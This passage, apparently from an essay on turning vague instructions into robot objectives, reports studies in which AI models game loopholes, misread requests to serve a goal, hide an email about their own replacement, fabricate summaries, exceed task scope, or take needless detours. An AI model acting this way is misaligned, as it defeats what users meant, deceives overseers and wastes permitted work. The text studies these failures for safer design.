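To choose the point, White uses a method from Erik Carlson that compares widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If the man prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series, but prefers some lower setting to 350, he should plan to stop at 300. He should use the smallest spacing at which he can still find a clear reversal in his preferences.

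The manager could compare routes at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres from the centre. Suppose they prefer the 3-metre route to the two longer ones, but think the 2-metre route is too dangerous. They would then fix the limit at 3 metres and refuse any closer route, however small the change. This stops the series of requests, but it also creates a threshold test, and a robot that loses points for travel will choose the route exactly 3 metres from the centre.

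Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about planning to stop at setting 25 and then stopping at 26, if 26 is also acceptable. Michael Bratman answers that someone who abandons the plan can expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop in time. That seems fair for a rational person, but a manager who has already approved 200 requests because each was for only a centimetre has less reason to expect that.

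Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose a sensible stopping point before living with the pain or the money. The manager has a milder version of this problem, since they may not know how well the robot steers or how the ground behaves after rain. They could follow Quinn and change the 3-metre limit when they learn this, but still refuse requests whose only benefit is a slightly shorter trip.

White's main objection is that a broken plan can't be what went wrong for someone who never made one. A man who drifts to setting 1,000 without a plan has still acted irrationally. In the yard, this method gives no protection if nobody set a limit.

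### Judging the whole course of action

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution concerns what they call vague projects, such as writing a good book. An author has to spend many afternoons writing, but could skip any one of them and still finish the book. The author must therefore write enough overall, and is permitted to write on a given afternoon even when reading the newspaper would be more enjoyable. Someone who reads the newspaper every afternoon fails to write the book, although no single afternoon was a mistake.

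On this account, the self-torturer has two vague projects: living relatively free of pain and making enough money. He is rational if he stops at any point where he achieves both acceptably, and nobody has to identify a step he should have refused.

An objective based on this idea would score the robot's whole series of routes. A series that ended 1 metre from the pit would fail however the robot divided up the move. But White complains that the account does not explain how to apply the principle to a particular decision. A manager who can only approve or refuse each day's request may find every request acceptable and still have to fail the series, perhaps after the robot has fallen in. An optimiser that scores better by continuing also won't stop just because it is permitted to.

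*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether vague projects exist, arguing that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. If the manager prefers more clearance to less, a graded score may be all the engineer needs. But the manager probably doesn't care whether the robot passes 40 or 50 metres away, so "keep away" seems to include some idea of how far is far enough.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose view Budolfson discusses, accepts that the loop of preferences can be rational but also ranks groups of settings. In her view, the man should choose a setting from the best group available, even though he would prefer the next setting up. The manager could likewise sort routes into "comfortably away", "doubtful" and "too close", and require a route from the first group. But the groups have vague edges, so a manager who compares each route only with the last could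 still let the robot drift from one group into another.

Judging the whole series is most useful when the danger comes from repetition. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of smoking, assuming that each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer. Suppose the robot always takes the same route, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of sliding into the pit on each trip. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of at least one slide is about 9.5%. The manager might accept each trip on its own and still reject that total. Comparing one trip with the next would not reveal the problem, because the trips are identical. The engineer could limit the total risk for the year, but would then have to decide how many trips were worth the risk.

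### Comparing with the starting point

White proposes that the self-torturer act as if he had made a sensible plan at the start, even if he didn't. He may take a step only if it could have been part of such a plan. The self-torturer's mistake is to judge each setting against the "shifting baseline" of the one before, rather than against all the settings he could have chosen.

White defends the idea with the example of a promise to buy milk on the way home. You may go to the pub first, let the nearest shop close and then walk farther to one that is still open. But you can't use the longer walk as an excuse for breaking the promise, because you caused the inconvenience. Similarly, a robot 1.5 metres from the pit's centre can't justify moving to 1.49 metres on the grounds that it is already so close.

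The manager would compare each new route with the original, which passes at 5 metres. They might accept passing at 3 metres to save 1.65 metres of travel, but might reject passing at 2 metres to save 2.16 metres. They don't need to have chosen a limit beforehand.

A man who refused only settings worse than the start could still lose nearly all his gains. On the curves Elson uses for his precise example, setting 15 is slightly better than 0, but its net value is only about 2, compared with 32 at setting 10. White avoids this problem by comparing each setting with every earlier one.

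The manager can also face a new sorites. If passing 2 metres closer than the original route is acceptable, 2.01 metres closer seems acceptable too. Carlson's widely spaced comparisons help with this. The manager could review the route only after every half metre of movement, or judge a mixed set of routes without knowing which one the robot currently uses. Either method would make it harder for the manager to justify a decision by citing the previous one.

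The comparison also depends on a reliable record of the start. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier steps, blames his pain on an injury and doesn't expect another offer. Each of his choices seems reasonable, even if he ends up in agony. A yard can lose its record when a new manager takes over or when software restarts and treats the current route as the original. If the rule allows up to 2 metres of movement from the recorded start, the robot can move from 5 metres to 3 under one manager, and from 3 to 1 under the next, who takes 3 metres as the start.

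## How language models read and use vague instructions

When an engineer replaces "away from the pit" with a number, anyone can look up the number. Many newer systems leave this step to a language model. The manager types "keep away from the pit", the model interprets the instruction, and the vehicle acts on that interpretation.

*Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) recommends something similar for virtual-reality interfaces. People say a cup is "next to the keyboard" without giving centimetres, so designers should expect such phrases and have the system work out the distances. This spares the manager from choosing a figure they couldn't defend. But the engineer may never see the number, which could also change from one run to the next. A model that chooses the distance may also earn a better score when the distance is small, whereas an engineer who writes "2 metres" gains nothing from a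 shorter trip.

### Where the number ends up

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn instructions such as "Stay away from chairs" into a short form with fields for the object, a speed limit and a "buffer" distance. They gave the model each of 12 instructions five times. By their count, it filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts, and it asked the user to clarify in the other eight. They don't say what made a buffer correct, so we can't tell whether people would agree with the model's distances.

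With this design, anyone can read the form before the robot moves. GPT-4o sets the buffer distance and doesn't optimize the route. The planner looks for the shortest route, but it can't shrink the buffer to save travel. The robot may still pass just outside the buffer.

Other systems never produce a distance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a model to label short stretches of robot behaviour as safe or unsafe. For "avoid the wine bottle", the model's instructions define failure as touching the bottle, pushing something into it or knocking it over, so a gripper that passes a millimetre away has not failed. That definition is reasonable for a bottle on a crowded table but would be a poor one for a pit. An engineer can find it in the instructions and change it. If a model goes straight from camera images and words to movements, the engineer can only estimate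 how close it lets the robot get by watching where the robot goes.

### Three explanations for a loose reading

Suppose a language model drives the vehicle. The manager tells it to keep away from the pit, and it passes 1.5 metres from the edge. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model lacks the human sense of the word. It would call 1.5 metres "away" even if nothing depended on the answer.
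- It guessed. The manager's phrase left several distances open, nobody told the model which one to use, and it drove on without asking.
- It picked the reading that served its goal. If longer trips had scored better, it would have kept further away.

Examples of distances that people accept would help with the first problem, and supplying the missing information would help with the second. Neither would be enough for the third, because the model would still exploit any vagueness left in the instruction.

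An engineer could test the first explanation by asking the model how far "away" is when there is no trip to make, and comparing its answer with people's. They could test the second by supplying the missing information and seeing whether the error disappears, and the third by rewarding longer trips while keeping the yard and the wording the same. If the distance then grows, the model's reading depends on its goal.

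The explanations can also overlap. If developers trained the model on a score that favoured short trips, it may have learned to treat 1.5 metres as "away" even in conversations that involve no trip. The first test would then suggest that the model lacks the human sense of the word, although the cause was a goal during training. To detect this, the engineer would have to compare the model before and after that training.

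### What models make of graded words

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 turns ten words of degree into numbers. The model controlled how architects in a simulated organisation divided their time among three tasks. In the simpler condition, Tabach asked for them to spend "slightly", "somewhat" or "drastically" more time on innovation, without giving their current share, and repeated each request 30 times. With random variation turned down as far as possible, the model's median answers were:

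| Word | Share of time on innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% or 65% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model roughly ranked the words by strength, but it treated the four weakest alike and gave "moderately more" a smaller share than "slightly more". It reproduced exact numbers perfectly when Tabach asked for them, so it lost the distinctions when interpreting the words.

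In the larger condition, each request stated a starting share, from 0% to 89%, which usually affected the model's answer more than the word did. When the share started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced answers about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words produced the same answer, 80%. Overall, separate tests found that the starting share accounted for 78% of the variation in the model's ranked answers and the word for 8%. At starting shares of 25% or less, however, the word accounted for 65% and the starting share for 13%.

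At 89%, close to the maximum, the model made small increases for the weaker words but no change in any of the 30 runs for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It declined 29 of 30 requests for a "dramatic" increase but acted on 28 of 30 for a "drastic" one, usually going to about 91%, a difference few people would expect between those two words.

It is sensible for the meaning of a vague phrase to depend somewhat on the starting point, since a share of 89% can't rise much, and the meaning of "near" also varies with the situation. But an engineer who tests "keep well away" in an open yard can't assume the phrase will produce the same distance in a narrow lane.

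Tabach points out two gaps in the experiment. It had no human comparison, and people might also give "slightly" and "mildly" the same number. It also had no request without a degree word, so 50% may be the model's answer to any request for more. The experiment still helps separate the explanations, because it didn't reward the model for a high or low share, so the model's odd readings didn't serve a goal the experiment had given it.

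*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared people with models that take both images and text, looking at how each uses words such as "this" and "that" for objects at different distances from the viewer. None of the models matched how people's choices change with distance, and some tended not to adjust to distance at all. This is the best evidence here that models lack the human sense of a spatial word, although choosing between "this" and "that" is a different task from deciding how far "away" is.

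A model may also understand the word but misjudge the distance. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, geometric tools for estimating distances in images. The model scored 0.46 out of 1 without the tools and 0.94 with the tools and the objects' true positions. When the positions came from real object detectors instead, it scored lower than it had without tools for almost every detector. A vehicle with this fault could interpret "away" as 3 metres, as the manager does, and still pass at 2 metres. An engineer has to rule out this fault before concluding that the model misinterpreted the word.

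A model may fail at a task even though it understood the instruction. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) tested a program that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. Its task was to pick up the bowl on a wooden cabinet, not the one on the stove, and put it on a plate. When they replaced "wooden cabinet" with a synonym such as "dresser", the arm never went to the wrong bowl in 250 attempts, but it completed only 67.6% of them. It completed every attempt with the original wording, so the synonym disrupted the arm's movements even though it was enough to identify the bowl.

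### Acting without the missing information

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out technical work on a company's software, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 69 tasks and worded each one 32 ways, keeping the simulated system and the correct action the same. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The researchers tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and no agent had to ask permission before acting.

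Between 27% and 46% of all runs ended with the agent changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. Among runs in which the agent acted, the figure was 56% to 68%. An unclear target did the most damage:

| Result when the agent acted | Target named exactly | Target least clear |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
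| Exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

A run can fall into both of the last two rows. Guessing is the natural explanation for the wrong targets, since the agents had no stated goal that favoured them and naming the right target prevented most of these errors. Guessing explains less about errors of scope, because agents still did too much in nearly a third of runs when they knew exactly what to act on. They acted about as often when a mistake was more dangerous, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones.

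How often agents asked a question depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs with OpenAI's own software and in 11% with another program.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can ask a question that has an answer when the target is missing, but has nothing definite to ask about when the intention is vague. If that is right, a vehicle might ask the manager "Which pit?" but not "How far is 'away'?" The second question would also help less, because the manager has no exact distance in mind.

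Many of the unclear wordings included vague words such as "old" or "stale", but the difficulty in these tasks was that several objects fitted the description and the user meant one of them. The results therefore concern missing information more than borderline cases.

### Choosing the reading that serves a goal

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a reason to misread a request. In one experiment, a model had between 10 and 10,000 objects, such as pencils. It had to keep as many as possible but give them away on request. A user then asked for "some".

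Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to keep its objects, handed over just one in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. In a separate check without the instruction to keep the objects, both models always answered that the user wanted more than one, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In one published answer, Llama wrote that it would interpret "some" as "the smallest possible quantity, which is 1". Choi and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

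The check was easy, because the models only had to choose between "one" and "more than one". A model might pass it and still have a poor idea of how many pencils would satisfy the user. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, doubts that models can yet infer the spirit of what people tell them, according to a news report quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

Giving one pencil also may not have been wrong, since it literally satisfies both of the model's instructions. Whoever told the model to keep as many as possible might be pleased. A vehicle would face the same conflict if its owner asked for short trips and the manager told it to keep away from the pit.

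Of the wordings in the study, "some" is the closest to a graded term because it leaves the amount open. But one pencil is the exact minimum that logically satisfies "some", even though hearers infer that the speaker wants more. "Away from" has no such minimum, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would settle in a borderline zone.

The second experiment used ambiguity. A rule in a card game might award points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H". Whether a black heart with an H qualifies depends on how a player groups the conditions. The rule is ambiguous but not vague, because both readings are exact.

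This experiment better isolates the effect of a goal, because Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the payoffs reversed. On their scale, a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would score 50, and one that always chose the more profitable reading would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. Most other models scored close to 50. So these three models sometimes changed their reading when only the payoff had changed, and neither a poor grasp of the words nor random guessing explains that. When neither reading allowed the better payoff, Claude accepted the worse one in 93% of cases.

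A version about taxes is harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-72B was the most likely to pick the reading with the lower tax, but it also nearly always predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, so according to its predictions there was little conflict between the client and the government to exploit.

The third experiment used 36 stories that psychologists had written to study people. Only three depend on the word "some", such as a request to put "some paper" in a printer. In others, the loophole is to do part of a job, such as washing a few of the dishes. These are closer to the vague case, since it is unclear how many dishes must be clean for the job to count as done, but the study doesn't report their results separately.

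Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured specification gaming in eight settings, none of which involves a vague spatial word. In one, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and it can pass a crude automatic check by inventing a summary of the missing article. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the settings at least sometimes. Grok 4 gamed them most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often.

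Two settings test whether a model is pursuing a goal or has misunderstood its instructions by changing only what the model stands to gain. In one, a model sorting a user's email finds a message from a colleague recommending a new assistant. The new assistant would replace the user's Slack assistant in half the cases and the model itself in the other half. The researchers measured gaming as how much more often the model hid the message from the user when the model itself would be replaced. An engineer could test the word "away" similarly, by changing whether a short trip earns any reward.

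They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason and rewarded their results. The later model in each pair gamed between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier one. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. This suggests that such training makes models more likely to pursue a score at the expense of what the user meant. Some of the increase may have another cause, because several of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the harder settings and so couldn't game them.

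Choi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the reasoning models they tested usually gave away more than one object. But those models had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, not from rewards of their own, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Explicitly prohibiting an exploit partly tests whether a model was guessing at what the instruction meant. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit, invalid sales almost disappeared. Some models may have been unsure which sales counted, though a rule can also make a model drop a plan it had already identified as wrong. The prohibition made much less difference in the coding settings, so guessing can't be the whole explanation there. To write such a rule for the pit, a manager would have to say which distances are too close.

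### How people use loopholes

People also obey the wording of a request while avoiding what the speaker wanted. For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) asked 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children had used loopholes, typically starting at age five or six and peaking at seven or eight. One child exploited the unspecified amount in "do some reading" by reading a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", exploited the overly narrow target by moving to a different couch.

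The researchers argue that people turn to loopholes when they don't want to do what someone asks but can't easily refuse. In a second study, 55 adults judged how much trouble children in short stories would get into, on a scale from 0 to 3. They rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than open disobedience and thought parents would find loopholes funnier. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that loopholes seem worse when they also involve a moral violation, so a driver who endangered others by skirting a pit would probably get less sympathy.

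A graded request can let someone do part of a task and still claim to have done it. In *Flirting with resistance*, a study of how children resist their parents, a 13-year-old who had to vacuum the living room did only the areas where people walked most, and he could still say that he had vacuumed. Vagueness also protects speakers. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* explains that someone who stays vague can deny having meant a particular thing if a listener objects. Similarly, a manager who said only "keep away" could insist after an accident that 2 metres was obviously too close.

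The pencil experiment reproduces the conditions Bridgers and colleagues describe, since the model had a reason to keep the pencils and was told not to refuse. But models responded less to the social situation than people do. The price of the objects did not consistently affect how many they gave away. In the stories, whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate made little difference, although it affects how likely people are to use a loophole. A human driver who cuts close to the pit has to answer to the manager afterwards. A model might behave as if it did too, but these results are a reason not to rely on that.

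### Robots told to "avoid" or "stay away"

Several experiments have given spatial instructions to robots that use language models, mostly to test which things the robot avoids. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person says "Stay away" and demonstrates a movement, and a language model infers what the person meant. In one example, the robot arm passes high above a table and over a laptop. The intended reading is "Stay away from the table", because the relevant distance is vertical for a bulky table and horizontal for a flat laptop. This inference can prevent a wrong-quantity error, but it doesn't determine how far away is far enough.

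In *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning* (2025), the robot's route came within 0.14 metres of an obstacle when the user said that the work zone was "empty today". When the user said "busy", the closest approach was 0.48 metres and the route was 38% longer. Neither instruction gave a distance, so the system chose the extra room itself. That was sensible, but nobody could have predicted either figure from the instructions.

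The most recent study, *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026), tested a simulated robot in a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital. The instructions were often just to move "carefully" or "safely". One model described camera images of places such as a wet aisle. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each place was worth a detour to avoid and which places were worse than others, and an ordinary planner found the route.

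The robot went where it should never go, such as past a worker on a ladder, in only 6.5% of the relevant supermarket problems and in none elsewhere. Its errors were mostly too cautious. It took a detour in 38% of the problems where none was needed, and in 42.5% with the stronger Claude Opus 5 as judge. In one case, Opus 5 was given a description that mentioned a cleaning sign but not the dry floor beneath it, and assumed the floor had a film of water too thin to see.

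When Endo and colleagues replaced the image descriptions with their own accurate ones, needless detours fell from 38% to under 6%. So Haiku could interpret "carefully" quite well once it had the facts. This fits the second explanation, except that Haiku was cautious when it lacked information, while the coding agents acted anyway. They may have differed because the researchers asked Haiku directly whether each place was worth a detour and didn't reward it for a short route.

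Each place in this experiment was a rectangle across an aisle, so the robot could only cross it or go around, and the experiment didn't test how close it would pass. Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a current model a word such as "near" or "avoid" and a reason to prefer a small distance, then measures the distance it chooses. The pencil experiment might lead us to expect a vehicle to pass close to the pit, while the supermarket experiment might lead us to expect a needlessly long detour. Neither prediction is safe, because the pencil experiment involved no distances and the supermarket experiment had no competing goal.

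## Choosing a distance when the boundary is uncertain

Suppose the engineer tells the robot everything they know about where "away from the pit" applies. The phrase clearly doesn't apply at 1 metre from the centre, clearly applies at 3 metres and is doubtful in between. The robot still has to choose one path for its 20-metre crossing.

The engineer could treat the doubt as ordinary uncertainty and assume that there is a true cut-off between 1 and 3 metres, with every distance in that range equally likely. A robot that passes inside the cut-off does harm *H*, which the engineer measures in metres of travel. If *H* = 1, the manager would accept one extra metre of driving to prevent one such pass.

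If the robot comes within *r* metres of the centre, the chance that the true cut-off lies further out is (3 − *r*)/2. The expected-cost rule chooses the path with the smallest value of

L(*r*) + *H* × (3 − *r*)/2.

With *H* = 1, the robot passes at 2.47 metres and accepts a 26% chance of being inside the cut-off.

### Why uncertainty and degrees recommend the same path

This formula is the earlier graded penalty with *w* = *H*. At 2.47 metres, a degree theorist says the robot is "away" to degree 0.74, while someone who believes in a hidden sharp line says it is 74% likely to be away. Both pick the same path because they multiply the harm by the same number (here 0.26), whether they treat it as a shortfall in truth or a chance of error.

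The engineer can read any membership function for "away" that rises from 0 to 1, not just the even ramp, as the chance that the cut-off lies at or within a given distance. The rounded ramp described earlier corresponds to a cut-off that is most likely near 2 metres.

With *H* = 0.6, both approaches send the robot straight through the pit, as the graded penalty did earlier, because the formula penalises passing one centimetre inside the line as much as driving over the centre. The engineer still needs a separate rule for the pit itself.

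Treating vagueness as ordinary uncertainty also takes a side in the philosophical dispute. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams considers treating moral words the same way and names epistemicism as the leading view that would support this, though he prefers another view that would also support it. An engineer can avoid the dispute by defining the "true cut-off" as the distance at which this manager would object, which is an ordinary fact about a person even if "away" has no boundary of its own.

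Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, proposes a different rule for cases where no fact settles the answer. The agent picks an answer at random, and that choice constrains its later ones. The robot might draw 1.7 metres and keep to it. This would stop the gradual creep towards the pit described earlier, because the robot could not draw again each morning. But if the manager did have a cut-off in mind, drawing at random would be a poor way to guess it. With *H* = 1, the average loss is 20.94, slightly more than from always passing at 3 metres.

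### Requiring "away" on every cut-off

A supervaluationist robot keeps a distance that counts as "away" under every admissible way of making the word precise. If the admissible cut-offs run from 1 to 3 metres, it passes at 3 metres whatever the harm *H*. Its path is 20.91 metres long, 0.29 metres longer than the expected-cost path for *H* = 1. Once *H* is above about 1.22, the two rules give the same path.

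The supervaluationist rule is simple and needs no estimate of harm, but its result depends entirely on the most demanding cut-off counted as admissible. If one cautious colleague persuades the engineer that 5 metres is also a reasonable reading, the path grows to 22.56 metres. By contrast, under the expected-cost rule with *H* = 1, a 1% chance that the cut-off is 5 metres changes the path's length by about 2 centimetres. Because the supervaluationist rule ignores how many people share a reading, the engineer has to decide which readings to exclude, and "admissible" is itself vague.

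Sometimes no action satisfies every cut-off. Suppose parked lorries leave only one lane past the pit, 2.5 metres from the centre. The rule forbids the trip. If the trip has to happen, the engineer could tell the robot to satisfy as many cut-offs as possible, but that requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and supervaluationism doesn't supply the weights. The expected-cost rule already includes them, and for *H* = 1 it would choose almost exactly this distance even without the lorries.

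A formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns training language models on uncertain scores, covers both average-case and worst-case planning. In terms of costs, with *p* for the chance of being inside the cut-off, the robot minimises

L(*r*) + β × log(1 − *p* + *p* × e^(*H*/β)).

When β is very large, this is the expected-cost rule. As β shrinks towards zero, the robot plans for the worst cut-off still possible. With *H* = 1, it passes at 2.63 metres when β is 5 and at 3 metres when β is 2. With *H* = 0.6, even the most pessimistic robot drives through the pit, because the worst that can happen is 0.6, which is less than the 0.91 metres of travel that passing at 3 metres adds. The supervaluationist rule differs because it requires "away" on every cut-off, however much travel that adds.

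### A database that answers only when every cut-off agrees

Minock and Mollevik built the rule into their map database. In their simplest example, distances are whole numbers from 0 to 20, and "near" means closer than some threshold. A teacher has said that 2 is near and 10 is not. Eight thresholds, from 3 to 10, fit both statements. Under all eight, 1 is near and 11 is not, so the database can classify both distances without choosing a threshold. But 5 is near under some of the thresholds and not under others, so the database leaves it unclassified.

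For real maps, the program finds the most cautious thresholds that fit the teacher's examples. For "a 10-minute stroll" in Washington, these might be 240 metres for "near" and 600 metres for "far". A museum 400 metres from a metro station would then be neither near nor far.

When a user asks for somewhere near without giving the context, the query tool first lists the places that are near in every context the user might mean. It then asks questions such as "Are you driving, walking, or biking?" and adds places as the answers rule out contexts. A robot could similarly start along the part of its route that is acceptable under every interpretation of its instructions, then ask which interpretation is intended before it reaches the pit.

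This system derives the admissible thresholds from examples, which is better than having the engineer guess them. But the examples have to be consistent. If one teacher calls 300 metres near and another says 250 metres is not near in the same context, no threshold fits both. Robinson and Wong's five map readers rarely agreed, so an engineer who pools several people's examples should expect such clashes and may need separate thresholds for each person. Minock and Mollevik call their experiments "encouraging" but give no figures for how well the answers matched what users wanted.

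### What an answer is worth

The expected-cost rule and the graded penalty give different results once the robot can learn more about the boundary. If the robot assumes there is a true cut-off and someone tells it where that is, it will drive exactly to the cut-off, or straight through if even that detour would be worse than the harm.

| Harm *H* | Best path without knowing | Cost, with expected harm | Average cost if it knew | Value of knowing |
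|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | through the pit | 20.60 | 20.39 | 0.21 m |
| 1 | 2.47 m from the centre | 20.88 | 20.44 | 0.44 m |
| 2 | 3 m from the centre | 20.91 | 20.44 | 0.47 m |
| 200 | 3 m from the centre | 20.91 | 20.44 | 0.47 m |

With *H* = 1, the robot should ask the question when asking is less of a burden than 0.44 metres of travel. The narrower question "Is 2 metres far enough?" is worth less. The robot passes at 2 metres after a yes and at 3 after a no, which saves 0.22 metres on average.

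Greater harm barely increases these values, because the robot can always avoid the harm by passing at 3 metres. An answer can save at most the unnecessary part of that detour. If the yard had no 3-metre route, an answer could be worth far more, because the robot might learn from it not to make the trip at all.

For a robot that treats "away" as a matter of degree, there is no exact boundary to discover. A degree of 0.74 fully describes how "away" 2.47 metres is, and "yes and no", which many people answer in borderline cases, is accurate. The manager can still choose a boundary by saying "Make it 2 metres", but this helps the robot only if the engineer has programmed it to replace its degrees with the manager's figure.

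The approaches also differ over repeated trips. If there is a true cut-off and the robot makes 100 trips at 2.47 metres, there is a 26% chance that every trip is too close and a 74% chance that none is. After one complaint, the robot knows that 2.47 metres is too close and moves out to 3 metres. If "away" comes in degrees, each trip falls slightly short and the robot learns nothing new about the word from a complaint. But a robot that learns from complaints has a reason to provoke them. After the manager approves 2.47 metres, a single pass at 2 metres has about a one-in-three chance of being too close, and could save 0.21 metres on every later trip. To prevent this, an engineer has to forbid such experiments or penalise them.

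An answer also gives the robot the exact location of the edge. All of the 0.44 metres comes from moving to that edge, so if the manager's "2 metres" was a rough figure, the robot will use up any slack in it. This is a reason to keep some criteria undisclosed, and the next section considers doing so.

### Programs that weigh a question against its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give language models the same calculation. The model lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is and imagines the answers to a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question,

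net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking.

The model asks the question with the highest net value and acts when none is above zero. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best rival method. The rivals included methods that ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold tuned by hand for the task. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, though, so a model that is overconfident about what "away" means will underestimate the value of asking.

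*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar test and compares it with a version that values any information, useful or not. The pit example shows why the two can differ. Learning the cut-off gives the robot the same amount of information and the same 0.47 metres whether *H* is 2 or 200. If the manager orders the robot to stay 3 metres away regardless, learning the cut-off still gives it that information but no longer helps it choose a distance.

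People seem to decide whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their requests for clarification using expected regret, which is how much worse someone expects to do without the answer than with it. For the robot with *H* = 1, expected regret is again 0.44 metres.

Current agents are much less reliable unless somebody builds in such a rule. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a small change means that it should refuse or ask. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. Where the requested action was ambiguous, no model got both tasks right in more than about 53% of pairs. The models were also no better at holding back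 when a mistake would change something, succeeding in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. This fits the earlier finding that coding agents acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones. Newer models may do better, but an engineer shouldn't assume that a robot is more likely to ask when the pit is deep.

### How large a margin should be

A robot can stray from its planned path even when the cut-off is agreed. Suppose harm begins at 3 metres, and steering errors at the closest point follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Each centimetre of margin, or extra distance beyond the cut-off, adds a little over 6 millimetres to the trip in this example. The best margin is the one at which the drawback of the extra travel from another centimetre would equal the benefit of the reduction in expected harm.

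The margin is 19 centimetres when *H* = 1 and 36 centimetres when *H* = 100. The harm is a hundred times greater, but the margin less than doubles because large errors are so rare under a bell curve. Real errors may not follow a bell curve. If the positioning system occasionally jumps by half a metre, neither margin is enough, and knowing how often that happens is more important to the engineer than improving the estimate of *H*.

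Margins work well against random error. With the same steering errors, a 30-centimetre margin would cut the chance of a breach on the earlier boundary path from 97% to about 0.7%. At a 3-metre limit, it would add 19 centimetres to the trip. A map error is harder to guard against, because the margin has to be at least as large as the error to prevent a breach.

Adding a margin does little about vagueness. If an engineer adds 30 centimetres to a 3-metre minimum, an optimiser settles at 3.3 metres. That does no damage if the engineer chose 3 metres because it is clearly "away", but with a 2-metre minimum the same margin leaves the robot in the doubtful range. Engineers can also count the same caution twice. The enlarged region in the well-clear simulations, for instance, added room for sensor errors to an official limit that was already a choice about acceptable risk.

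### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Another way to handle noise is to use two cut-offs, as many thermostats do. The robot counts as too close from when it comes within 2 metres of the centre until it is 3 metres away. With a single 2-metre cut-off, a robot at 2 metres whose readings vary by a few centimetres could switch its alarm on and off many times a second. With two cut-offs, the readings would have to vary by a metre for that to happen.

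The arrangement resembles Raffman's account of a speaker who, after switching to "not far", also stops applying "far" to positions they have just passed. Under this arrangement, two robots at 2.5 metres can get different verdicts because they arrived from different directions. A manager who sees only the robots' positions might find that hard to accept.

Using one distance to enter a state and a larger one to leave it prevents flickering, but an optimiser can exploit the gap between them. Suppose a robot told to wait near a fence counts as "near" once it comes within 1 metre, and keeps that status until it is 1.5 metres away. If its next job lies in the other direction, it will touch the 1-metre line and then back off to almost 1.5 metres while it waits. Similarly, if a robot must stay 3 metres from a pit only after setting off an alarm at 2 metres, it can pass at 2.01 metres without the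 stricter limit ever applying.

### Reading unclear constraints strictly

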